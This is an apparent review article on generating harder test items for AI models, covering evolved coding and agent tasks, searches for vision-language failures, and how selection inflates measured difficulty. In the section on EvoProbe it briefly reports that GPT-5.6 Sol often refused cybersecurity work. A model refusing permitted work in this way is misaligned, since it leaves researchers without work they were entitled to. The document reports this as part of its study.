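| Training problems | LiveCodeBench v6 Hard | LiveCodeBench-Pro Easy | Evolved medium problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 64.6% | 30.5% |
| 880 originals | 45.1% | 70.8% | 33.7% |
| 586 evolved | 47.6% | 71.8% | 38.2% |
| Both sets | 48.7% | 72.9% | 37.3% |

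Evolved tasks helped more than the originals on all three sets, even though there were fewer of them. But the improvements over the originals are small. The combined set's advantage on the public tests is about three problems out of 80 and two out of 96. The trained scores are also all somewhat too high, because each is the best average that two training runs reached at any point, as measured on the test itself.

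The result is still evidence that part of the difficulty reflects real skill. Training on tasks that were hard only because of wrong tests or vague statements should not have improved the model's performance on sound problems written by people. The result is weaker evidence that evolution produces especially useful tasks. In this kind of training, the model learns from the difference between each attempt's reward and the average for that problem. If all 16 attempts succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model already reliably solved at least 404 of the 880 original problems, while every evolved task had to be one it sometimes failed. A fairer comparison would use human-written problems equally hard for the model.

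### Agent tasks built from tool calls

Tasks for customer-service agents need a different kind of search because they depend on a database and a conversation as well as a question. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) starts from τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated airline, retail or telecom customer. An attempt succeeds if the database ends in the required state. People who write such tasks usually invent a story first and then work out which tools the agent must call, which leaves many combinations of tools untested. TASTE first chooses a sequence of tool calls and then writes a story that requires it.

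Most random sequences make no sense, so TASTE learns which tools plausibly follow one another. For each pair of preceding tools c, it chooses the next tool t with probability

P(t | c) ∝ (S⁺(t | c) / S⁻(t | c))^T.

S⁺ is how often t follows c in sequences that a language model judged plausible, and S⁻ is the same frequency in sequences it judged implausible. Suppose that, after a cancellation, "change the booking" comes next in 1% of plausible sequences and 20% of implausible ones, while "send a refund certificate" comes next in 20% and 5%. The ratios S⁺/S⁻ are 0.05 and 4, so with T = 1, the sampler is 80 times as likely to choose the certificate as the booking change. The system updated these counts over 3,000 attempts. By the end, the judge accepted 86.7% of the sampled sequences, compared with 6.7% when tools were chosen uniformly at random. The sampler therefore learned to produce sequences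 that the judge accepts, but these may not match what real customers need.

For coverage, TASTE samples 2,000 sequences and groups similar ones. Replacing one flight search with another counts as a small difference, and replacing a search with a cancellation as a large one. TASTE takes the most central sequence from each group, 50 for the airline and 114 for each of the other two businesses, and has a model write the customer's instructions and the database records. It then makes the task harder without changing the required calls, by making the customer vaguer or less cooperative and adding decoys to the database, such as a fully booked flight on the right route.

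Scores fell sharply for most agents. These are the success rates on the 50 airline tasks, with one of two models playing the customer.

| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash as customer: old tasks | New tasks | GPT-5.2 as customer: old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 34% | 82% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% | 49% | 58% | 34% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 49% | 41% | 48% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 64% | – | – |

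Gemini 3 Flash is ahead of GPT-5.2 on the old tasks, whichever of the two models plays the customer. On the new tasks, each agent is ahead only when the other model plays the customer. With 50 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 7 points, so this reversal could partly be chance, but the scores clearly depend in part on the simulated customer. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the basic tasks and checked that they could be solved, and Gemini 3 Pro made them harder. This may be one reason Gemini 3 Flash's score fell more than most other agents' scores.

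Length also makes the tasks harder. The required sequences for the airline grew from an average of 2.8 calls to 11.4. Small error rates compound over more calls, so at 95% success per call, the overall success rate would fall from 86% to 56%. Length doesn't explain all of the difficulty, though. Keren and colleagues compared tasks before and after the final hardening step, which keeps the calls the same, and found that success was 36% to 55% lower afterwards.

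TASTE does not change the tools. In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) also change the tools, by adding a capability such as payment in instalments, creating a shortcut between existing functions, or removing a function. Agents that kept notes from an earlier version often made fewer tool calls but completed fewer tasks, because their notes were outdated.

### Evolving tasks and checkers together

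A harder agent task usually needs a new checker. If a task that asked for a chart is changed to also require a particular colour scale, the old checker would still accept a chart in any colour. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, November 2026) presents CUA-SEE, which changes the task and its checker together. It starts from 100 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work in programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor.

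For each evolved task, the system lists each requirement and matches it to something it can read from the application's state. It keeps checks that still apply, updates those whose expected value has changed, deletes obsolete ones and adds new ones. A second agent, which cannot see the checker, builds a finished version of the work. The checker must reject the starting state and accept the finished one, and the two agents then review each other's work.

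Three agents guided four rounds of evolution. Two others, Qwen-3.7-Plus and GPT-5.5, were tested but did not influence the tasks. The table gives averages over all five agents. From round 1 onwards, the mean score includes partial credit.

| Round | Mean score | Tasks fully solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 77.6 | 77.6% | 19.5 |
| 1 | 60.6 | 35.8% | 27.4 |
| 2 | 59.7 | 31.8% | 32.7 |
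| 3 | 54.0 | 23.0% | 37.4 |
| 4 | 47.5 | 16.4% | 39.3 |

The largest fall comes in round 1, when the new checkers replaced OSWorld's, so some of it could be due to stricter or faulty checking. In the email program Thunderbird, the five agents' scores fell that round from 86–100 to 30–41. There were only about seven Thunderbird tasks, but the checkers also had trouble reading the program's state. Wang and colleagues argue that longer runs and rising agreement with people rule out a drift in the checkers, but this is better evidence about the later rounds than about the switch. Running the new checkers on the original tasks would measure the switch's effect directly.

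Human reviewers agreed with the checkers on 84% of 400 runs, and agreement rose from 81% to 89% over the four evolved rounds. All 400 runs came from one agent, Kimi-K2.6, so the checkers may be less accurate for agents that solve tasks differently.

From round 1 to round 4, the three agents that guided the search lost 13.4 points on average and the two outside agents lost 12.7, so the added difficulty was not specific to the guiding agents. Some of it may come from the limit of 50 steps per task. By round 4, Qwen used 47 steps on average and Gemini 3.5 Flash used 45, so many of their runs must have stopped at or near the limit.

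### Goals that nobody can reach

*CODA-BENCH* (2026), which pits a task generator against a solver, describes how making a task harder can also remove information the solver needs. Impossible tasks are a common result. Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, generate household tasks for teams of simulated agents that each have private information and can send only a few messages. Before accepting a task, they let agents attempt it with all the private information revealed. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks were physically impossible even for fully informed agents. Passing the check doesn't guarantee that agents can succeed with limited information and few messages.

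TASTE instead gives a solver agent hints, which are the required tool calls in random order with some details removed. Keren and colleagues tested this check on older τ²-Bench tasks that people had already judged sound or faulty. In retail, 97% of the tasks that passed were sound, and they conclude that a task that passes is almost certainly valid. But only nine of the 86 retail tasks were faulty, and the published rates imply that two of those nine passed. If half of newly generated tasks were faulty, and sound and faulty tasks each passed at the same rates as in retail, only about 79% of the accepted tasks would be sound. More reassuringly, Keren and colleagues manually checked all 15 new tasks that no agent had solved and found every one valid.

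A successful run is more direct evidence that a goal can be reached, so *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) has several different agents attempt each task. It also uses their runs to test the checker. This method can't confirm that a task is sound if no agent solves it.

### Checkers that reject correct work

A successful run is useful evidence only if the checker can tell that it succeeded. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write checkers for 222 agent tasks and tested the checkers on solutions known to be right or wrong. Depending on the model, the checkers rejected 79% to 96% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the right ones. In one banking task, a checker written by GPT-6 Astra rejected all nine correct solutions because they included a harmless database query missing from its list of permitted tools.

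Most wrong rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. A search can filter out these checkers by discarding tasks with a pass rate of zero, as the gpt-oss-20b experiment did. A checker that accepts one correct method and rejects another is harder to notice, because it can produce an ordinary pass rate, such as 30%. CUA-SEE's independently built finished state would not reveal this error if that state was built with the accepted method. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend testing each checker on several different correct solutions.

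Checkers for existing benchmarks make mistakes too, sometimes by accepting solutions they should reject. Yin and colleagues excluded 35 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed.

### One model's quirks

Even when a task is achievable and its checker is sound, a model can fail for reasons unrelated to skill. *EvoProbe* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) generated cybersecurity tasks from summaries of where earlier agents had got stuck. The study left out GPT-5.6 Sol because it often refused to do security work. A search targeting that model would have counted its refusals as difficulty and produced more tasks of the kind it refuses.

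Their difficulty filter relied on a single model, removing every task on which an early version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash got full marks. In the second round, the share of tasks that models solved in all three attempts fell by 40%, from 10.42% to 6.25%. These rates are based on small counts, 15 and 9 successes among 144 pairs of a model and a task. The average score, which gives partial credit, fell by 11.8%, with a drop for each of the eight models.

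*EnactToM* uses past failures more directly. Its generator is a coding agent that reads example tasks before writing new ones. Tasks that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek-V3.2 had failed made up 80% of the examples for the standard half of the benchmark and 90% for the hard half. Gemini Flash, whose failures were not used to select examples, completed 42.5% of its runs on standard tasks and 4.2% on hard ones, so the difficulty transferred to it. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose failures were used, did better on the hard tasks, completing 8.3% of its runs compared with 2.5% on the standard ones.

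Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often say what their partners know but can't reliably act on it. Their review of 40 failures supports the second half, since 37 were breakdowns in coordination, such as an agent naming the right cabinet only after its partner had put the object in the wrong one. But the gap between saying and acting depends on the choice of tasks. On the hard tasks, Gemini Pro answered the questions about its partners' knowledge correctly in 63.3% of runs and completed the task in 6.7%. On the standard tasks, it answered correctly in 27.5% and completed the task in 39.2%.

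## Searching for images and questions that vision-language models get wrong

A vision-language model takes an image along with text, so a test item for it is usually a picture with a question. This allows far more possible items than for a text-only model. One system described below stores each picture as a 32 by 32 grid of codes, each with 8,192 possible values, which allows 2^13,312 different grids, not counting the choice of question. Nearly all of them would be meaningless patterns, so a search has to start from something realistic.

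A search can keep a photograph and vary only the question, edit the photograph, render a scene from a list of settings, or prompt an image generator for a new picture. This choice largely determines where the correct answer comes from. If the scene is rendered, its settings already include the answer, such as whether a seat belt is fastened. If the image is a photograph, a person or another model has to look at it to determine the answer, and another model may share the weaknesses of the model being tested.

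None of the vision-language models targeted below is among today's leading ones, so the failure rates describe older or smaller models.

### When the image generator is wrong

An image generator may draw something other than what its prompt describes. In *Auto-Comp*, Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki (2026) prompted Stable Diffusion 3.5 to draw objects in given colours. To check the pictures, one program counted the objects and the model Gemma 3 12B named their colours. With a white background, 26.4% of the pictures meant to show two coloured objects passed every check, but only 3.1% of those meant to show three did. Most of the three-object pictures that reached the colour check failed it. The automatic checks may have rejected some correct pictures, though people agreed with their results in 94% to 98% of cases.

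Newer image generators are much better at simple scenes. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) notes that recent ones score about 90% on GenEval, an older test with a few objects per picture. On the paper's own 801 deliberately hard prompts, the best generator, Nano Banana Pro, met every requirement only 23.9% of the time.

Even if 90% of generated pictures matched their descriptions, that would be too low for a search that doesn't check the pictures. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures do not match, and the target model misreads 5% of the other 900. If the target describes the 100 faulty pictures correctly, the search will record 145 failures, of which 100 are the image generator's mistakes. A search that builds on the failures it records would then move towards scenes that the generator draws badly.

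### Training a model to ask hard questions

*FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using photographs of everyday scenes. Its question writer, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, receives a photograph, one of 24 subjects (such as colour or counting) and one of eight styles (such as negation or a hypothetical change). It writes several questions about that photograph and subject, and the target model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, answers them. A question scores 1 if the target's answer is wrong, 0 if it is right and −1 if the question cannot be answered from the photograph.

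Training then makes the highest-scoring question more probable relative to the lowest-scoring one. If four questions score 1, 0, 0 and −1, the model learns to favor the first over the last, which both encourages difficult questions and discourages unanswerable ones. Because the two questions concern the same photograph and subject, the model learns better wordings and styles rather than learning to favor difficult photographs.

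GPT-4o judges each answer five times. If its verdicts vary or its stated confidence is low, a person judges the answer instead. GPT-4o's confident verdicts matched people's 88% of the time, so the training scores still contain many errors.

After four rounds of training, the target's accuracy had fallen from 86.6% to 65.5%. Xu and colleagues also tried the questions on five models that had not been targets:

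| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 69.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 67.5% |

People scored 100%, but people also decided which answers were correct, so this mainly shows that they agreed with one another. The table omits the models' accuracy on questions from an untrained writer, so readers can't use it to judge how much of the difficulty transferred. Tracking three outside models during training gives better evidence. Their failure rates rose until about the fourth round and then levelled off or fell, while the target model's kept rising. Xu and colleagues stopped at the fourth round for this reason, so the outside models influenced the final question writer.

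Another of their results looks like a labelling error. In a comparison of question writers, they report that GPT-4o failed 34.47% of the trained writer's questions. This is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 83.9%, and 34.47% is exactly the failure rate of the Qwen target.

Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, also train a question writer on photographs, but add a reward for variety:

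R = λ₁(d₁ + d₂)V(1 − C) − λ₂(1 − V).

V is 1 if the question is valid, and C is 1 if the target answers correctly. Only a valid question that the target gets wrong can get a positive reward, and an invalid one gets a penalty. The λs are fixed weights. The first variety term, d₁, is 1 minus the question's similarity to the most similar earlier failure on the same photograph. The second, d₂, is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of stored questions that begin with the same two words. If 99 stored questions begin with "How many", another one has a d₂ of 0.01, while a question with a new opening has a d₂ of 1.

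With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as both question writer and target, training raised the failure rate on valid questions from 32.2% to 47.6%. Without the two variety terms, the rate reached 66.7%, but the questions followed a few templates and tested 108 skills instead of 126.

Gemini 3 Flash, which had no part in the training, judged the final results, so the question writer could not raise its score just by exploiting the training judge. However, people agreed with only 75% of Gemini's verdicts on whether the target had failed and 80% of its verdicts on whether a question was valid.

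Jain and colleagues also varied both the question writer and the target. The larger target, Qwen3-VL-8B, failed 29.4% of the questions from the 3B writer and 39.0% of those from a 7B writer. On questions about user interfaces, its failure rate rose from 23.5% with the 3B writer to 50.0% with the 7B writer. A failure rate for a skill therefore depends on the question writer as well as the target. These figures do not show whether questions that are hard for one target are also hard for another, because Jain and colleagues do not state that they gave one target's questions to another.

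### Changing the image and the words together

*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) edits both the image and the text of an item. Its program converts a photograph into the grid of codes mentioned above, replaces the most common codes wherever they occur, and turns the grid back into a picture. Other models paraphrase the text. The target is then tested on four versions: the original, one with only the image changed, one with only the text changed, and one with both changed. VLTest attributes a failure to the combination of changes only if the target passes the first three versions and fails the last.

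In one item, the new image had slightly different shading on some donuts, and the new question asked "Which color do these donuts have?" instead of "What color are the donuts?" The target answered "brown" to the first three versions and "yellow" to the fourth.

Converting a photograph to codes and back can itself change colours, the number of objects or lettering. Duan and colleagues discarded the 2% to 6% of seed items whose correct answer changed in this way. For the rest, they used the converted photograph as the original, so that all four versions had passed through the same process.

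An edit may change the correct answer, so a changed output is not necessarily a mistake. A judge model, Llama 4 Maverick, first decides whether the original answer is still correct for the edited item, without seeing the target's output. It then decides whether the output is wrong. In the main experiment, the judge confirmed 81.7% of 148,314 suspected failures and found that the correct answer had changed in another 14.8%. People agreed with 89% to 95% of the confirmed failures in the samples they checked.

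The two edits also need to be checked together. Suppose a caption says a car is red. Darkening the car leaves the caption true, and so does changing the caption to "bright red" while the car keeps its original colour. With both edits, the caption is false. In 8.3% of the suspected joint failures, each edit alone preserved the answer but the two together changed it.

Even a confirmed joint failure need not involve any special difficulty in combining images with words. Let m be the log-probability the target gives the right answer minus that of the wrong answer it chose for the joint version. If the effects of the two edits simply add up, then

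m(both) = m(image changed) + m(text changed) − m(original).

If m is 3 for the original and either edit alone lowers it to 1, the formula predicts −1 for both edits together, so two small effects are enough to cause the failure. If either edit alone lowers m only to 2, the formula predicts 1, and a failure means that the edits interact. Only 16.5% of the joint failures that Duan and colleagues could analyse this way were due to interactions.

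The totals also overstate the variety of the failures. VLTest found 85,390 joint failures from 600 pairings of a model and a seed item, or about 142 per pairing. Many are probably variations on the same weakness, and Duan and colleagues warn that they counted failing inputs rather than distinct faults.

### Searching over scenes in a car

Sorokin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, tested systems that describe a car's interior from a camera image. A rendering program drew each scene from settings such as the lighting, the position of a suitcase and the direction of a baby seat. A genetic algorithm mutated and recombined the settings to lower the tested system's score while keeping the scenes varied. The comparison method chose settings at random.

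The target has to identify 12 features. Eight of them, such as the seat belt and the baby seat, have a weight of 0.10 each. The other four, such as the driver's gender and a cola can, have a weight of 0.05 each. A perfect description scores 1, and two mistakes on the more important features lower the score to 0.8. The table gives the share of scenes that counted as failures under two definitions.

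| Target | Any mistake: search | Any mistake: random | Score of 0.8 or less: search | Score of 0.8 or less: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 88.2% | 71.7% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0% | 38.2% | 15.2% | 1.5% |
| BMW prototype | 66.5% | 37.2% | 20.8% | 5.7% |
| Lighter BMW prototype | 61.7% | 30.0% | 14.2% | 2.3% |

A fifth target, the small model MoonDream2, failed on every scene under both definitions of failure, with both search and random sampling. The tenfold improvement that Sorokin and colleagues highlight is for Gemini, which failed on 15.2% of scenes from the search and 1.5% of random ones. If any mistake counts as a failure, the failure rate with search is at most about twice the rate with random sampling. The search was therefore most useful for finding scenes where a model made several mistakes. It found hardly any groups of failures that random sampling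 missed, at least when the targets answered fixed questions.

To check the results outside the simulator, the researchers rebuilt 53 rendered scenes in a real car, with a doll as the baby. Three people confirmed that the real scenes matched the rendered ones. For 89% of the features, the lighter BMW system was either right on both the rendered and real images or wrong on both. The share of rendered mistakes that recurred in the real car would be more informative, because agreement would also have been 89% if the system had misread 11% of the features in the rendered images and none in the real car.

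Sorokin and colleagues also tried using image generators to make the scenes more realistic. The generators sometimes moved the driver's arms or the camera, so the settings no longer matched the picture.

Free-form captions caused a different problem, because the program scored them by their similarity to a template filled in from the settings. One caption scored 0.56 and counted as a failure. Sorokin and colleagues say it omits the driver's gender and the state of the seat belt, but the caption describes the driver as "buckled into the driver's seat".

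### Matched items and control versions

The scenes that a search returns differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference caused a failure. Auto-Comp fills in templates instead of searching, which produces matched items with the same objects on a white background and in a realistic scene. The target must pick the right caption. In the "swap" test, the wrong captions exchange the colours or positions. The "confusion" test adds captions with repetitions, such as "a red cube and a red sphere" for a picture with a blue sphere.

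The table shows the accuracy of SigLIP 2 Giant on matched pairs with two objects. The model is one of the strongest of the 20 caption-matching models in the main experiment.

| Test | White background | Realistic scene |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, swap | 72.1% | 69.0% |
| Colour, confusion | 52.3% | 41.8% |
| Position, swap | 61.4% | 75.2% |
| Position, confusion | 61.2% | 72.4% |

Realistic scenes make it harder for vision-language models to match colours but easier to match positions. A search for the questions models fail most often might find many colour questions about cluttered scenes, but it wouldn't show that models can answer position questions better in the same scenes.

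Matching is essential here because the image generator failed on different combinations of objects and colours in the two conditions, so the full sets are not comparable. On those unmatched sets, the same model's score on the colour swap test was slightly higher with realistic scenes, at 75.1% against 74.0%. Even in the matched pairs, the realistic scenes differ in both the picture and the caption, which is more elaborate. Sbrolli and colleagues mostly blame visual clutter for the drop in colour accuracy, but separating the picture's effect from the caption's would require the four versions used in VLTest.

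GenOlympiad has a similar control for tasks in which a model draws the picture. One prompt describes a novelty compass whose red needle points south, with the noon sun marking south. Models tend to draw the needle pointing away from the sun, as on an ordinary compass, perhaps because they follow habit instead of the unusual rule. Hu and colleagues instruct the AI agent that proposes their tasks to test such explanations by replacing the unusual rule with the normal one. If the task is still hard, the unusual rule was not the main cause. A model that also draws an ordinary compass incorrectly, for example, may be unable to align a needle with the sun.

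The agent also has to try telling the model a number it was supposed to calculate, and reducing a large count to five. If the task becomes easy, it was testing arithmetic if the number was supplied, or counting if the count was reduced. Hu and colleagues do not report scores for these control versions, so it is unclear how many of the final tasks would pass.

Controls for image questions need some care. If a model says that a six-fingered hand has five fingers but answers correctly for an ordinary hand, it may have ignored what it saw. It may also say "five" every time because it can't count fingers. Asking it to count six pencils would help distinguish these two explanations.

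### Misperception, faulty reasoning or a faulty item

A wrong answer has at least three possible explanations: the model misread the picture, it reasoned badly about what it saw, or the image or reference answer is faulty. In one question, Xu and colleagues ask how many cars there would be if 20 more were added. Suppose the photograph shows three cars, so the reference answer is 23, but the model answers 20. Three further tests would help find the cause.

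| Explanation | Model counts the cars in the photograph | Model gets the full question with "there are three cars" instead of the photograph | People answer without seeing the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misperception | Wrong | Right | 23 |
| Faulty reasoning | Right | Wrong | 23 |
| Faulty image or answer | Either | Either | Another number, or no agreement |

If the model passes both of its tests and people answer 23, the difficulty is in doing the two steps together. Xu and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply when there were more than five objects to count, which suggests misperception. They also found that adding a hypothetical condition to an otherwise simple counting question often led to wrong answers, which suggests faulty reasoning.

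Sbrolli and colleagues provide the most complete set of checks. People chose the right caption in 93.5% to 97.5% of cases, so most of the items were sound. A language model given only the captions did little better than guessing, so the wording did not reveal the answers. SigLIP 2 Giant picked the right colour 91.7% of the time when shown one object on a white background. If its errors were independent, it would get two colours right about 84% of the time, but it scored only 54.3% on the two-object confusion test. Poor colour recognition therefore explains only part of the failure, and the model also has trouble matching each colour to the right object.

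The grader can also be wrong. When the judge model in GenOlympiad directly answered 117 hard questions about generated pictures, its answers matched people's 68.4% of the time. When it first marked the relevant objects with boxes or lines and a program then did the counting or measuring, agreement rose to 91.5%. If the marking fails, Hu and colleagues leave the task out instead of scoring it as zero. This keeps the grader's failures from lowering a model's score, but it removes more tasks for weaker models, so the models' final scores cover somewhat different tasks.

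Rewriting the prompt can help show whether an image generator fails at reasoning or at drawing. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts for the image generator GPT-Image-2.5. On tasks with a hidden calculation, such as drawing 23 dice that add up to 131, the share of fully correct pictures rose from 6.5% to 55.8%. The generator could evidently draw many of these pictures once another model had worked out what they should contain. On tasks about space and perspective, the share fell from 18.4% to 12.5%, so either the generator had trouble drawing the pictures or GPT-5.6 Sol could not put the solution into words.

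## How selection distorts measured difficulty

A search saves an item because the target did badly on it in a handful of attempts. Sometimes the item is easy and the target was unlucky, and sometimes the answer key or the checker is wrong. Such items may be rare among the candidates, but they make up a larger share of the saved items because the search selects for failures.

### Chance failures

Suppose a search generates 1,000 valid items. The target solves 950 of them 80% of the time and the other 50 only 20% of the time. The program tries each item four times and keeps those solved at most once. An easy item gets through with probability

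0.2⁴ + 4 × 0.8 × 0.2³ = 0.027,

so about 26 of the 950 do. A hard item gets through with probability 0.82, which adds 41. The program therefore keeps about 67 items, and 39% of them are easy. During the search, the target solved these items 17% of the time. On fresh attempts it will solve them 43% of the time, because the easy ones go back to their usual 80%. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

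| | Four attempts, at most one solved | Sixteen attempts, at most four solved |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items kept, of 950 | 26 | 0.003 |
| Hard items kept, of 50 | 41 | 40 |
| Pass rate during the search | 17% | 16% |
| Pass rate on fresh attempts | 43% | 20% |

With sixteen attempts and the same 25% cut-off, an easy item would survive in only about one search in 300. Trying more candidates would not narrow the gap between 17% and 43%. Ten thousand candidates with four attempts each would leave about 670 items with the same gap.

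Attempting every item sixteen times would take 16,000 runs. Giving twelve more attempts to only the 67 surviving items takes about 800 extra runs. Keeping those solved at most three times in the twelve removes nearly all the easy items, but also about eight hard ones. Because these twelve attempts helped select the items, the final score needs new attempts. Selection also makes rejected items look easier than they are, which is one reason M-GATE's unselected sentences look easier than the full pool.

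Xu, Yan and colleagues measured the effect on real problems in *Phantom Gains* (2026). They gave Qwen3-8B eight attempts at each of 10,999 mathematics problems and kept 1,163 with a pass rate near one half. Their average pass rate was 52.2% during selection and 55.2% on 128 fresh attempts. The shift is small partly because the problems came from the middle of the range, where lucky and unlucky results partly cancel. This cancellation does not occur in a search that keeps only the lowest pass rates.

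The same experiments show that a model can fail an item many times and still be able to solve it. The model failed all 128 attempts at each of 25 of the 60 AIME problems. In another 128 attempts at each, with no training in between, it solved seven of the 25 once. A rule like HARDEN's, which discards items with no success in ten attempts, will also discard about 6% of the items that the target model solves a quarter of the time. Even with the most deterministic sampling setting, verdicts on 16 of 200 problems changed between two runs, mostly because the server processed many requests together.

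The data used for selection can't reveal this bias. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explain why with a coin example in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. If someone flips many fair coins ten times each and keeps only those that land heads every time, the kept coins have the same record as coins rigged to always land heads. The only way to distinguish them is to flip them again.

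Engstrom and colleagues examined this bias in ImageNet-v2, a replica of the ImageNet image benchmark. Its creators selected images by the share of annotators who accepted the label, so that the new images would be as clear as the old ones. In the original annotations, the acceptance rate was 73% for the new images and 71% for the old ones. When Engstrom and colleagues collected new annotations from 40 people per image, the rate was lower for the new images, at 80.7% against 85.2%. Models had scored 11.7 percentage points lower on ImageNet-v2 than on ImageNet, but after correction for the selection bias, only 3.6 points remained unexplained.

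### The winner's curse

The highest of several noisy measurements is, on average, an overestimate, an effect called the *winner's curse*. A search for hard items selects the lowest measured pass rates, which are underestimates on average, so the items look harder than they are.

The bias can be large even when the search has found no harder items. Suppose a program rewrites an item eleven times, every rewrite has a true pass rate of 50%, and the target tries each one ten times. The lowest-scoring rewrite will show a pass rate of about 25%. HARDEN has the same number of rewrites and attempts in one generation if every variant passes its checks, so it matters that HARDEN reports no retest.

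Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the size of the error. If the true values of K candidates have standard deviation s, and the measurements have independent errors with standard deviation e, the expected error in the winner's score is

κ × e² / √(s² + e²).

Here κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.59 for eleven. The formula assumes bell-shaped distributions. For the eleven identical rewrites, s is 0 and e is 0.158, so the error is 25 percentage points. If the rewrites' true pass rates varied as much as the noise, the error would be 18 points.

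Hu and Tang studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of selection items. They also scored the resulting instructions on 600 items that were not used for selection. In pre-registered runs with 16 selection items, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on the unused ones. With 256 selection items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. GEPA, an established program for optimising prompts, also overstated its gains. Starting from a strong prompt and using 16 validation items, it reported gains of 25 points on two tasks where the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

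### Corrections for models and for items

Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not improve Hu and Tang's complete runs. Testing the first and latest instructions on 64 unused items did remove the average bias from the reported gain, and it reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as many of the gains.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN, a method for reporting scores after a search over prompts. SIREN freezes a shortlist of prompts, then repeatedly splits a separate pool of questions in two, using one half to weight the prompts and the other to compute the scores. In tests with 11 models on mathematics and law questions, picking and scoring the best prompt on the same data gave results that averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above a common reference, while SIREN's average errors were at most 0.2 points.

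That comparison favors SIREN because the reference is calculated with SIREN's own weights. With the settings in the experiments, a prompt that scores 35% gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 25%. The reference is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, and a truly better prompt would score above it even without luck. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with fresh-data results for its own selection rule, the errors were almost equal, at 0.22 points for picking the winner and 0.24 for SIREN.

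*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) uses resampling to estimate how much selecting the top model on a leaderboard inflates its score. The method draws a smaller random set of tasks from the benchmark, ranks the models on it, and records how far the winner's score on that set exceeds its score on all the tasks. It averages this excess over thousands of draws and scales it to the full number of tasks. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, it lowered the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%, and 13 of the 173 entries were too close to separate from the top. In a check that ranked models on half of each benchmark and rescored them on the other half, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

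Scoring on fresh data works for choosing items as it does for choosing models, but items need new attempts rather than new tasks. A leaderboard's winner was lucky in which tasks it got, whereas a searched item looks hard because the attempts at it were unlucky. Splitting the saved items into two halves would not help, because the same unlucky attempts put items into both. SIREN's repeated splits do work if the program splits the attempts. It can select items on eight attempts, score them on another eight, and then swap the two sets. The two selections will contain somewhat different items, so the average of the two scores describes the selection rule better than it describes any one published test.

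*Shrinkage*, which pulls extreme measurements back towards the average, can be applied here, but with more risk. The 1,000 items in the first example have an average pass rate of 77%, and with four attempts only about 30% of the variance in their measured pass rates reflects real differences between items. The usual formula would therefore raise the saved items' estimated pass rate from 17% to 77 − 0.30 × (77 − 17), or 59%, but their true pass rate is 43%. The formula overcorrects because the items form two separate groups instead of a bell curve. A search also keeps changing the population it draws from, so a correction estimated in the first generation may be wrong by the tenth.

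The leaderboard correction does not apply to items found by search. It treats the tasks as random draws from a fixed population and each model's answers as fixed, but a search chooses its items deliberately, and the randomness is in the answers. Resampling the attempts instead would not solve this, because an item with no successes in four attempts will have none in any resample.

### Flawed items

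Fresh attempts also do nothing about an item with a wrong answer key, which the target will fail every time. If a share q of the candidates are flawed and always failed, and the target fails a share f of the valid ones, the flawed share of all failures is

q / (q + (1 − q)f).

Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate items are flawed and the target model fails all 20. If it also fails 10% of the valid items, that adds 98 real failures, and flawed items make up 17% of the total. A stronger target that fails only 1% of the valid items has about ten real failures, so the flawed share rises to 67%. To bring that share back to 17%, the validity check would have to let through only two flawed items in 1,000 instead of 20. A check that was adequate for last year's model may therefore be too weak for this year's, even though the items are no worse.

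Audits of existing benchmarks have found shares in this range. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of the 138 tasks that the older model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%), although three experts had screened each task before the benchmark's release. One task's tests required a function name that its description never mentioned. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so they matter far more than the 0.9-point correction for luck at the top of its leaderboard.

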